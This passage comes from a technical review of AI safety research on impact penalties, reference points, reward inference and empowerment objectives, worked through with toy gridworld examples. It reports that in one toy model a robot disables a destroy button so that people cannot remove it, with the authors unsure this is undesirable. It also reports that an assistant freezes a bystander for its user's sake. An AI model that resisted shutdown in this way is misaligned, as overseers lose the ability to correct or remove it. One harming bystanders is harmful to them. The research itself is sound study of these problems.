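The main danger for the plain planner is that white cells carry a large penalty, so it favors a short route. If they do, the demonstrator also lost a lot of reward, so subtracting the demonstrator's return removes much of that danger. The remaining danger comes from red cells, which the demonstrator never entered. On average the shortcut is 1 point better with or without the subtraction, so the two policies agree at λ = 1.

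This experiment is the clearest published counterpart to the example of staying and going. Both policies were as cautious as the method allows about the same posterior, but they differed on whether to enter the red cells. A designer who asks for a cautious robot has therefore not specified what it should do. Brown and colleagues cite earlier findings that regret against a baseline policy is the more suitable aim when a good baseline is available. Someone has to judge whether the demonstrator was good, just as someone who uses the starting-state baseline has to judge whether the world was in good order. In another test, Brown and colleagues had no demonstrations, so they had to use the plain return.

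### Comparing with the best available plan

A designer can also avoid singling out any state or person by comparing each plan with the best one available under the same candidate reward. The shortfall is the plan's *regret*, and a *minimax-regret* planner picks the plan whose largest regret across the candidate rewards is smallest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret this way for a set of possible worlds that can differ in both their rewards and how actions work. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with worst-case planning, although the two recommend the same choice only in special cases.

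*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off everyone is now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many people would prefer a new policy, but not how strongly they feel about it. The new policy could turn out worse than the status quo, so the worst-case rule keeps the status quo whatever the vote. The minimax-regret rule adopts the new policy if the share of people in favour is larger than the average welfare today, so it would adopt a policy that 70% of people favour when average welfare is 0.6.

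Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which plan minimax regret selects, since the constant raises the value of every plan equally, including the best one. In the example of staying and going, staying has a regret of 10 under reward 1 and going has a regret of 3 under reward 2, so the robot goes, whichever option the designer sets to zero. The rule still has a reference, which is the set of plans open to the robot. Adding a third plan worth −100 under reward 1 and 14 under reward 2 changes the robot's choice. The third plan has a regret of 110 under reward 1, so the robot would never choose it, but it raises the best value under reward 2 to 14. Under that reward, going now has a regret of 13 and staying has a regret of 10, so the robot stays.

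Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the reference point depend on what the reward will be used for. Their agent knows only that the true reward lies in the set of rewards that fit the feedback, and it minimises the greatest loss over that set. For planning, the loss is the shortfall from the best policy under each reward. For imitating a given policy, it is the difference from that policy's return. The same feedback can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on the loss, and the feedback does not determine which loss to use. They also calculate the greatest loss that remains after the best choice. If it is too large for the intended use, the designer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

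### Reward models that differ by a constant

Developers of language models have met the same problem. They often train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) concludes that these differences are the most one can hope to learn. To guard against errors, some developers train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of its scores, which amounts to worst-case planning with a handful of candidate rewards.

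*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that each of these models may add its own constant to every answer to a question, which makes the minimum "meaningless". If one model adds 100 points to every answer, its score is never the lowest, so the minimum doesn't change when only that model marks an answer down. The remedy is an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also centres scores on zero, so that the spread between its models reflects uncertainty rather than arbitrary offsets. Both remedies put the zero near the middle of the answers seen in training, which is similar to using the training features as the reference point, the choice that worked best in *Inverse Reward Design*.

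Theoretical work on learning from comparisons writes the reference into the objective. The algorithm of Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps every reward r that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one does, and then chooses the policy π with the largest value of

minimum over r of [ J(π; r) − average of r over reference trajectories ]

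where J is the policy's expected reward. They need the second term because the comparisons limit only how much two trajectories differ in reward, not the reward of either one. The reference can be any known distribution of trajectories, though they generally recommend the one that supplied half of the training data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that subtracting such a baseline does not change which policy is optimal, and includes it for the same reason. An algorithm in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) has a switch between two modes. In one it plans with a single estimated reward and uses no reference. In the other it plans for the worst reward in a set and subtracts the value of a reference policy.

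The reference can also move. Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the model maximises its worst-case improvement over the previous round's policy across a set of candidate rewards. Repeating the old policy gives zero improvement under every candidate, so the new policy is no worse than the old one if the true reward is in the set. The worst-case objective in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts no reference value. The analysis instead assumes that the features average to zero, which makes the average answer worth zero under every candidate reward.

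Some recent work leaves the zero open. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula for combining uncertain scores:

r̃ = −β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

With a very large β this is the average, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. The scores have no fixed common zero, and every setting short of the average can depend on which zero is chosen, so moderate caution also needs a reference point. With β = 4 and the raw numbers from the example above, going scores 3.4 and staying scores 1.5, so the robot goes. If staying is set to zero instead, going scores −0.4, so the robot stays.

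The closest approach to an impact penalty comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the true reward could be anything that correlates with the written one to a degree ρ, measured on the situations that a known reference policy visits. They also require every candidate to have the same mean and the same spread under that policy. The value of the shared mean makes no difference to the best policy, but sharing it gives the reference policy the same score under every candidate. Planning for the worst candidate then amounts to maximising

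ρ · R − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − R²)

Here R is the average written reward, scaled so that the reference policy gets zero, and χ² measures how much the agent's visits to situations differ from those of the reference policy. The derivation starts from caution and uncertainty about the reward, and ends with a task reward minus a penalty for departing from a default. The penalty has about half the weight of the reward when ρ = 0.9, and 2.3 times the weight when ρ = 0.4. The researchers know of no principled way to choose ρ, and designers of impact penalties have the same difficulty with β.

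Liu and colleagues proved that the expression is a lower bound on the agent's true improvement over the reference policy, as long as the agent visits only situations that the reference policy also visits. In other situations, their assumptions place no limit on how bad the reward could be, so an agent that planned strictly for the worst case would never enter them. In tests that included simulated traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, their policies had better worst-case scores than an earlier method that also penalises distance from a reference policy. These scores exclude any trajectories that entered situations the reference policy doesn't visit.

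### Where the likeness to a penalty baseline ends

A reference point can make a cautious agent interfere, just as a baseline can. Suppose the robot in the sushi restaurant is a worst-case planner and can stop the belt. One candidate reward values an eaten dish 1 point above a dish on the belt, and another values it 1 point below. If the designer assigns zero to the initial state, letting the customer eat has a worst case of −1 and stopping the belt is worth 0, so the robot stops the belt. If the designer instead assigns zero to what happens when the robot does nothing, stopping the belt has a worst case of −1 and letting the customer eat is worth 0, so the robot lets the customer eat. The two designs have the same posterior and the same degree of caution, but their reference points differ in the same way as starting-state and inaction baselines.

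Some of the other reference points also resemble a baseline, though others do not:

| Reference point | What the agent does when in doubt | Nearest impact-penalty baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | stays where it is | starting state |
| Training features | reproduces familiar outcomes | none of the three |
| The demonstrator's return | avoids risks the demonstrator did not take | none of the three |
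| The previous round's policy | repeats it | stepwise inaction, loosely |
| The best plan under each reward | depends on the other plans | none |

Worst-case planning differs from an impact penalty in ways that favour inferring the reward. If every candidate reward ranks one plan above another, a worst-case planner prefers the higher-ranked plan whatever the reference point. In the restaurant, a robot whose candidate rewards all assign value to the customer's meal will leave the dish alone even if the initial state has the value zero. An impact penalty with the starting-state baseline has no such exception, because it does not depend on what anyone wants. Worst-case planning also does not penalise a change for its size, so a robot can rearrange a whole room if all its candidate rewards favour the plan, yet will hesitate over one square of unfamiliar ground.

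Evidence also weakens the reference point over time. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that crossing the lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10, and Alice's answers to a few questions narrow that range to between −1 and +1. The worst case for crossing is now −1, which is better than the detour at −2, so the robot takes the shortcut. By contrast, the designer sets the weight β on an impact penalty, and it doesn't change however much the agent learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with badly specified rewards.

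The claim that inference only moves the baseline is therefore correct for a cautious agent wherever its candidate rewards disagree about which plan is better, which is also where a designer wants caution. An agent that averages over its candidate rewards needs no reference point, but it loses the caution that kept it off the lava.

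## Whether averaging over rewards leads an agent to stop other people's changes

An agent that plans by the average of its candidate rewards can choose between plans without a baseline, but it may still take the customer's sushi. If it expects to learn later what people want, it does better by keeping every option open until then, and the customer would remove an option by eating the sushi.

### Waiting for the true reward

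In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a *delayed-specification assistance game*. The assistant starts with a probability distribution D over possible rewards and learns nothing more until the human reveals the true one at a random time. In one of their examples, the kitchen of an empty restaurant doesn't know what the first customer will order, but it can prepare for a range of orders.

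Once the assistant knows the reward, it follows the best policy for it. What it should do before then is less obvious. The main theorem says that if the human reveals the reward at time t, the value of the assistant's policy is

(1 − γ) · E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ) ]

R̄(s) is the reward of state s, averaged over D. POWER(sₜ) measures how well the assistant could do from sₜ onward if it knew the reward, averaged over D and scaled to match the reward for a single step. While it waits, the assistant should therefore try to get high average reward and to be in a good position to do well under whichever reward turns out to be true.

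The balance between these aims depends on when the human reveals the reward. If that is unlikely to happen for a very long time, the second term shrinks to zero and the assistant can do no better than maximise R̄. If R̄ is the same in every state, only the second term can affect the assistant's choice.

The result is simpler if the human has the same chance p of revealing the reward at every step. The assistant should then act as though its reward were

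R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here V(s) is the most discounted reward the assistant could collect from s if it knew the true reward, averaged over D. A designer who expects to correct the assistant after about ten steps would set p to 0.1.

### How the baseline cancels

There is no baseline in R′. Turner and colleagues show that one can add it without changing anything. They rewrite the reward at step i as

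R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) · [ V(s′ᵢ) − V(sᵢ) ]

where s′ᵢ is the state the world would be in at step i had the assistant done nothing since the start. This looks like an impact penalty with the initial inaction baseline. The fraction p/(1 − p) has the role of the weight β. It is about 0.11 when p is 0.1 and exactly 1 when p is 0.5, so the weight follows from how soon the designer expects to correct the assistant.

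The proof starts from the sum of R′ over all steps, subtracts p · V(s′ᵢ) at each step, and divides the result by 1 − p. The states s′ᵢ depend on the starting state and on what happens when the assistant does nothing, but not on the policy the assistant follows. The subtraction therefore "only subtracts a constant", which is the same for every policy. The best policy doesn't change, and it also wouldn't change if the designer subtracted the value of the starting state instead.

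The sushi restaurant shows when a baseline does matter. Suppose the agent's average ability to serve the possible rewards is 8 while the dish is on the belt and 3 once the customer has eaten it. The agent can stop the belt or leave it running. The table gives the extra reward for each choice and the agent's preference.

| How a difference counts | Starting-state baseline (8): stop / leave | Initial inaction baseline (3): stop / leave |
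|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0 / −5, stops the belt | +5 / 0, stops the belt |
| Losses only | 0 / −5, stops the belt | 0 / 0, no preference |
| All changes | 0 / −5, stops the belt | −5 / 0, leaves the dish |

With the plain difference, stopping the belt is 5 points better under either baseline. The baseline matters only when the designer ignores gains or penalises them as well as losses. For example, the agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* estimates how other agents value a situation, but it needs a reference state because its penalty is meant to cover only negative effects.

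The cancellation also requires that the agent can't influence the baseline. It can influence the stepwise inaction baseline, because each comparison starts from the state its earlier actions produced. Suppose an agent earned the plain difference from this baseline at every step. It could carry a vase to the end of the belt and hold it there. Doing nothing would let the vase smash, so the agent would earn a reward at each step for preventing that.

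### What the gridworld tests measured

Turner and colleagues used their game to grade an existing method, attainable utility preservation, which uses the stepwise baseline and penalises all changes. They compared an agent using this method with one that had only the task reward, in the world with the crate and the world with the pacing person. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They scored each agent as if someone had revealed a new true reward after ten steps, adding what the agent had already earned under that reward to the most it could still earn.

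| True reward | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share on which the penalised agent did better | 78% | 49% |
| Its average lead on these | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Its median lead on these | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Its lead when the reward was 1 for the goal and −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Its lead when that reward had the opposite sign | −2 | −20 |

The penalised agent gained a lot when the side effect was bad and lost little when it was good. In the crate world, it was also better prepared for most random rewards than the agent without a penalty. In the other world, the two agents were about equally well prepared, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed.

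These results support the score as a measure of side effects. They provide little evidence about interference, because neither world includes a person making a lasting change that the agent could block. They don't test the cancellation either. In an extra run, the researchers removed the absolute value from the penalty and got the same behaviour, but the formula in that run penalises gains in ability and rewards losses, the reverse of what the theorem recommends. The researchers also say that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline remains "more of an art than a science".

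### The price of having no baseline

The two-state example from Krakovna and colleagues is the better test for interference. Its states are x₀, where the dish is on the belt, and x₁, where the dish has been eaten. The agent receives a *future-task reward* for being able to complete a later task, whose goal is x₀ with probability F(0) and x₁ with probability F(1).

In their model, the present task ends with probability 1 − γ at each step and the future task then begins. Added up over all the steps after the first, and leaving out the overall weight on future tasks, the two policies are worth

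- following the default: γ · F(1)
- staying put: γ · [ F(0) + γF(1) ]

With γ = 0.9 and both tasks equally likely, the default is worth 0.45 and staying is worth 0.855. Staying keeps the task at x₀ possible and only delays the one at x₁ by a step, which reduces that task's value by a tenth. The agent therefore blocks the change unless tasks at x₁ are at least ten times as likely as tasks at x₀. With γ = 0.5 they would only have to be twice as likely, so an agent that gives more weight to the future interferes more readily.

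This reward is close to what an agent would use in the delayed-specification game. Turner and colleagues describe the 2020 method as approximately a special case of their own, in which D is uniform over rewards for reaching a single state. The incentive to save the sushi thus comes from solving the game correctly under a very uninformative D. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximises its own ability to achieve things may prevent people from correcting it.

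### Counting only what would have been possible anyway

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive with their reference agent, which has to reach the goal too before a future task pays. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ after the first step and can never return to x₀, so the task at x₀ is now worth nothing to anyone. What remains is

- following the default: γ · F(1) = 0.45
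- staying put: γ · γF(1) = 0.405

The agent now has no reason to keep the dish from the customer, no matter how likely tasks at x₀ are. It even loses a little by staying, since it would reach x₁ one step late.

The same thing happens in any deterministic world, because the agent's ability counts only up to the level the agent would have had by doing nothing. This is again truncation, which the researchers say produces the same incentives as the loss-only penalty in relative reachability.

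Their experiments tested whether the filter also weakens the protection against side effects. The sushi column below gives the average number of interferences per episode, and the other columns give the average number of side effects. In the coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can trap boxes on the way. The exact method computes the value of each future task directly, while the learned one estimates it with a neural network.

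| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

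The baseline nearly eliminated interference. It had no effect on the other columns, as one would expect, because nothing in those worlds changes unless the agent acts. A reference agent that stands still can still do every task that was possible at the start, so the filter removes nothing.

The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. For example, suppose the customer comes in on only one day in ten, and the only future tasks considered are those that need the dish on the belt. If the simulator draws the agent's day and the reference agent's day separately, an agent that leaves the dish alone finds both dishes intact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving the dish out of the customer's reach raises this to 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. If both agents face the same day, as they would with Krakovna's fixed random seed, the probability is 0.9 whether or not the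 agent moves the dish, so it no longer has that incentive.

### If the agent knows what the customer wants

A supporter of reward inference can reply that the agent took the sushi because nobody had told it anything about the customer. The experiments gave every goal state the same probability, as if a person were as likely to want the sushi to stay on the belt as to want to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues present F as a distribution over future tasks and suggest learning it from human feedback as future work. One can also read F as a belief about what people want, though their paper doesn't go that far. On that reading, evidence that the customer wants to eat raises F(1) and lowers F(0), and with enough evidence the agent lets her eat without needing a baseline.

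The 2022 formula makes it possible to work out how much evidence is enough. Let q be the probability that the customer wants the dish eaten, in which case x₁ is worth 1 point per step and x₀ nothing. With probability 1 − q it is the other way round. Then V is (1 − q + γq)/(1 − γ) while the dish is on the belt and q/(1 − γ) once she has eaten it. Comparing R′ in the two states, the agent lets her eat if

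q/(1 − q) > 1 − p + p/(1 − γ)

The left side is the odds that she wants the meal.

| Chance per step of learning the true reward, p | Odds needed, γ = 0.9 | Odds needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| almost 1 | 10 | 100 |

The bottom row reproduces the result from the two-state example. In the top row, the agent never expects to learn more, and it lets her eat as soon as it thinks she is more likely to want the meal than not. So averaging over rewards does not by itself lead an agent to interfere on weak grounds. The agent demands stronger evidence because it expects to get an answer later and the meal can't be undone.

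Whether that is a fault depends on how long the answer takes. If the robot can ask the customer and get a reply in the next step, holding the dish is reasonable. But with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that is 90% sure she wants the dish (odds of 9) stops the belt and waits ten steps on average for confirmation, which a person would find annoying. An agent with the initial inaction baseline and a loss-only measure has no incentive to stop the belt, even with no evidence about what she wants.

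The reply also has a gap. In the 2022 game, the human can communicate but can't change the world, and she does nothing until she reveals the whole reward. The customer's eating therefore has to be modeled as part of the environment, like the belt's movement, and the agent learns nothing when she reaches for the dish. Turner and colleagues call this assumption simplistic, although they think it captures many real situations.

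Other assistance games do let the human act. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the player places and breaks blocks in the same world as the assistant, which needs a model of how people behave to learn from these actions. In such a game, reaching for the dish would be evidence that the customer wants it. Suppose she reaches for it 95% of the time if she wants it and 5% of the time if she doesn't. An assistant that started with even odds would, after seeing her reach, put the odds that she wants it at 19 to 1. That is enough for every entry in the table except the 100. An assistant with a poor model of people may be less sure what her movement means, but it won't necessarily interfere as a result. In the block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that loses confidence in its reading of the human typically chooses not to act.

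### One person's assistant and everyone else

The evidence reduces the assistant's incentive to stop the customer only if her wishes are part of the reward. An assistant that works for someone else in the restaurant has less reason to take her wishes into account.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The paper measures a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much their choice of action affects where they will be three steps later. An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

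They trained assistants on 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other pursued the user's goal. The figures are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost out.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
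| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last condition, the assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

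The paper calls the goal-pursuing method "goal inference", but according to its appendix the assistant can see the user's goal, so more certainty about the user's wishes would not have helped the bystander. The experiment shows what can happen when an agent has the right reward for one person and that reward leaves out everyone else.

Measuring disempowerment against a random assistant also affects the numbers. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing. The freezing would count under either baseline.

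Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They ran it on another 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user received less reward.

### Keeping people's options open instead of the agent's

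In the work of Krakovna and Turner, V measures what the *agent* could achieve. This is partly why their agents without a baseline take the sushi, since a dish the agent has kept from the customer is still available to the agent. Several researchers have tried measuring what other people could achieve instead.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent at the end of its task according to how well others could then do, averaged over a distribution of their possible value functions. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and has to leave it somewhere for several others. With the average, the agent moves the doll closer to most of them. With a worst-case version, it places the doll to suit whoever is furthest away. With a third version, which ignores improvements on the starting state, it leaves the doll where it was because moving it would make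 things worse for one of the others. As in the delayed-specification game, the baseline appears only in the version that treats losses and gains differently.

Caring about others can also be a reason to interfere. In another example from the same paper, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the owner's loss a weight of 1, it walks around the garden itself. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence so that the third agent has to go around as well, because one more trespass would count as a loss of 200 points. Unlike an inaction baseline, the average does not distinguish harm the agent causes from harm it fails to prevent.

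Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an agent that doesn't try to find out what people want. It looks at a wide range of goals a person might have and asks how likely she would be to reach each one, given how people behave and what the agent itself will do. If C_g is her discounted chance of reaching goal g, her power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

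where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. They suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can choose freely among k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits.

In the customer example, there are two possible goals, the dish left on the belt and the dish eaten, and a discount of 0.9 per step. While she can choose, the chances are 1 and 0.9, which gives log₂(1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits. If the robot would stop her from eating, they are 1 and 0, which gives 0 bits. After she eats, they are 0 and 1, which also gives 0 bits. The robot gains nothing by taking the dish away, because an option it would never let her use does not count as hers.

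The agent does gain from delay, because she has the choice only until she eats. Heitzig and Potham find this effect in their analysis of commands. Before an irreversible action, the robot may ask the human to confirm, partly to catch mistakes and partly because waiting keeps the decision open. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the human could not reach the goal. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the robot acts once the human has given the order and confirmed it once.

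Their objective also covers bystanders. It adds up everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least. At one natural setting, nothing the robot does for one person can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. A robot with this objective would have a strong reason not to freeze a bystander for the user's convenience.

Experiments with such agents are still small. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a robot with an earlier version of the measure in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a human's way to her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, though it had no information about where she wanted to go. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to language models that help people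 write code. It trains the assistant to complete text only until a real decision comes up, and to leave that decision to the person.

Because the 2026 objective has no inaction baseline, the robot also has an incentive to stop people from getting rid of it. In a toy model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that for most settings the robot disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they used it. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press either button too often or believes they depend on it too much. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that disabling the buttons is undesirable, since the robot does so only when it increases people's power by their measure. But it is interference by the definition used for impact penalties, and someone who wants the robot gone would probably not accept the measure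 as a reason.

They suggest a compromise with assistance games. The robot would start with no information about people's goals, weight each possible goal by its belief, and update that belief on evidence. A designer could choose how fast the robot learns. With no learning it would only preserve options, and with fast learning it would act more like an ordinary assistant. The belief would have the same role as F in the sushi example, except that it would weight the customer's options.

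## Whether agents that infer the reward undo wanted effects

An agent that lets the customer eat her sushi may still smash a vase it has just rescued. Agents with the initial inaction baseline did this because the vase would have broken without them. An agent that infers the reward does not compare outcomes with what would have happened without it, but it can have other reasons to undo the rescue. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their agents in the vase world, so the answers here are derived from their formulas, not from experiments.

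Suppose the robot has lifted the vase off the belt and stands beside it. If the robot puts the vase back on the belt, the vase travels for four steps and then smashes, and the robot can't catch it again. With γ = 0.99 and no final step, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 points. The four steps on the belt contribute 3.9 points, and the steps after the smash contribute 96.1.

### Rewards per step and rewards for an event

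A robot that maximizes expected reward might think there is a 90% chance that Alice wants the vase intact and a 10% chance that she wants it smashed. If she wants it intact, the robot earns 1 point for each step the vase is intact. If she wants it smashed, it earns 1 point for each step after the smash. The expected reward is then 90 points for keeping the vase and about 13 for putting it back. The robot keeps the vase as long as it thinks Alice is more likely to want it intact than smashed, and the designer doesn't have to set a penalty weight.

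The robot does undo the rescue if it takes its instruction to mean 50 points, once, for getting the vase off the belt. It already has the points and would earn no more by leaving the vase where it is or by putting it back, so even a slight preference for the starting arrangement makes it put the vase back. This reading is awkward to express in Shah and colleagues' model, where reward depends only on features of the present state. The designer would have to add a feature such as "the vase has just left the belt".

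A robot that is unsure which reading is right has a reason to keep the vase. If every training episode ended when the vase left the belt, both readings would have produced the same behaviour in training, and *Inverse Reward Design* treats such rewards as equally likely. Keeping the vase is then 48 points better on average. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the written reward is correct for the training world. If the robot smashed rescued vases in training and the designer didn't change the reward, the robot would take that as evidence that she didn't mind.

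### Where a pull toward the start comes from

Shah and colleagues expect the reward inferred from the state of the world to favour the status quo, while the specified reward probably asks for some change. The two therefore conflict. To see how this could happen in the vase world, suppose Alice put the vase on the belt just before the robot arrived, and the designer has set T, the number of steps she is assumed to have acted, to 1. She could have left the vase on a table instead. If b is the value to her of a vase on the belt, RLSP gives her choice the probability

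P(on the belt | b) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ)

If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate of b is 0.4. The robot infers nothing about broken vases, because no vase can reach the end of the belt in one step. It therefore assigns a positive value to a vase on the belt and zero to a smashed one. Putting the vase back is worth 0.4 × 3.9 = 1.6 points.

However, the vase was also intact at the start, and a preference for intact vases discourages the robot from undoing the rescue. If the robot had inferred a weight of −1.0 for broken vases, as it would from a vase that had survived ten of Alice's crossings, putting the rescued vase back would gain 1.6 points and lose 96. Penalties with the starting-state baseline preserved the rescue for a similar reason.

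The designer's choice of T, the assumed number of past steps, can determine which preference the robot infers from the same observation. Suppose the designer sets T to 20, and Alice was certain to put the vase on the belt at some point in those steps. The vase is still intact only if she did so in the last four. The chance of that is 0.2 if she didn't care whether it smashed, but 0.87 if a broken vase is worth −1 per step to her. Leaving aside any value she puts on the belt itself, the best estimate for a broken vase is now about −0.57, easily enough to make the robot keep the vase.

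### How much the instruction has to count

RLSP plans with the sum θ_Alice + λθ_spec. With T = 1 and b = 0.4, the λ at which undoing begins to pay depends on how the designer wrote the instruction:

| Specified reward | The robot puts the vase back if |
|---|---|
| 50 points once, when the vase leaves the belt | λ has any value |
| 1 point for every step the vase is off the belt, intact or not | λ is below 0.4 |
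| 1 point for every step the vase is intact | λ is below 0.016 |

In the first row, λ multiplies points the robot has already collected, so no amount of tuning helps. In the second, the robot compares 0.4 per step on the belt with λ per step off it. In the third, it would give up λ for every step after the smash in return for four steps at 0.4. With k steps before the smash, undoing pays when

λ < b · (γ⁻ᵏ − 1)

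A belt that takes 50 steps raises this threshold from 0.016 to 0.26, because discounting shrinks the weight of a smash that far away. For impact penalties, Krakovna recommended rewarding the agent for each step the task stays done. That therefore works here too, provided that λ is large enough.

Shah and colleagues also tried combining the rewards by centring the prior for Alice's reward on the specified one. They explain that this only moves the conflict into the prior. Alice gives an instruction because she wants to change something she has arranged, so what she asks for will predictably differ from what the state reveals. But the prior has to give the specified reward a high probability, or the robot won't do what she asked.

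In one version of the vase example, the specified reward is −1 for each step on the belt, which is equivalent to the second row of the table, and it has full weight (λ = 1). As the designer widens the prior, Alice's past action counts for more. The robot begins to undo the rescue at a standard deviation of about 1.4 if the prior is centred on the specified reward, and at about 1.9 if the robot adds the two rewards instead. In tests on the room, train and battery worlds, Shah and colleagues found little difference between the methods, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust.

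### A worst-case planner

Caution can also make the robot undo its rescue. Suppose the robot considers two candidate rewards. Under the first, Alice loses 1 point for every step that a vase is broken and doesn't mind where an intact vase is. Under the second, the belt leads to a waste crusher, Alice wants the vase gone, and she loses 2 points for every step that the robot keeps it off the belt. The robot has its 50 points under both.

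| | She wants it intact | She wants it gone | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vase on the belt set to zero:** keep it | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| put it back | −96 | 0 | −96 |
| **Vase beside the belt set to zero:** keep it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| put it back | −96 | 200 | −96 |

If the initial state is the zero point, the robot puts the vase back on the belt. The threshold is 0.96 points per step for keeping the vase off the belt. Above this, the worst possible outcome of keeping the vase is worse than the worst possible outcome of smashing it. If the zero point comes from training runs that ended with a rescued vase beside the belt, the robot keeps the vase off the belt.

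A worst-case planner that includes the crusher among its candidates acts the same way however probable the crusher is. If the wrong state is set to zero, this planner is less safe here than one that maximizes expected reward. An expected-reward planner that gives the crusher a 1% chance keeps the vase, with an advantage of about 93 points, whichever state is set to zero.

### Separating Alice's task from her background preferences

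Shah and colleagues suggest dividing the inferred reward in two. One part would describe the task Alice was doing, such as going to the black door. The other would contain the *frame conditions*, the things she wanted left alone while she did it, such as unbroken vases. The robot would then ignore her old task and plan with

θ_frame + λθ_spec

In the vase example, the 0.4 for a vase on the belt belongs to Alice's task, so the robot would remove it from its reward and no longer have a reason to undo the rescue. It would keep any weight she puts on unbroken vases, which would give it a reason to keep this one safe even after receiving a one-time reward. If RLSP has inferred no such weight, the robot is again indifferent.

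*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* uses a similar division and describes a penalty for large changes as a coarse approximation of the background part. Replacing that penalty with an inferred θ_frame would be more selective, since θ_frame could protect the vase without protecting its place on the belt.

It is hard to tell the two parts apart. Shah and colleagues propose modelling a person with several subgoals, or several people with different goals, and treating whatever stays the same across them as the frame. If Alice loads the belt, Bob waters the plants and both avoid breaking vases, only avoiding broken vases counts as part of the frame. But in a workshop where everybody loads the belt, "vases belong on the belt" would count too, and the robot would again have a reason to put the vase back. The method would also miss preferences that nobody had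 to work for, such as Shah and colleagues' example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there.

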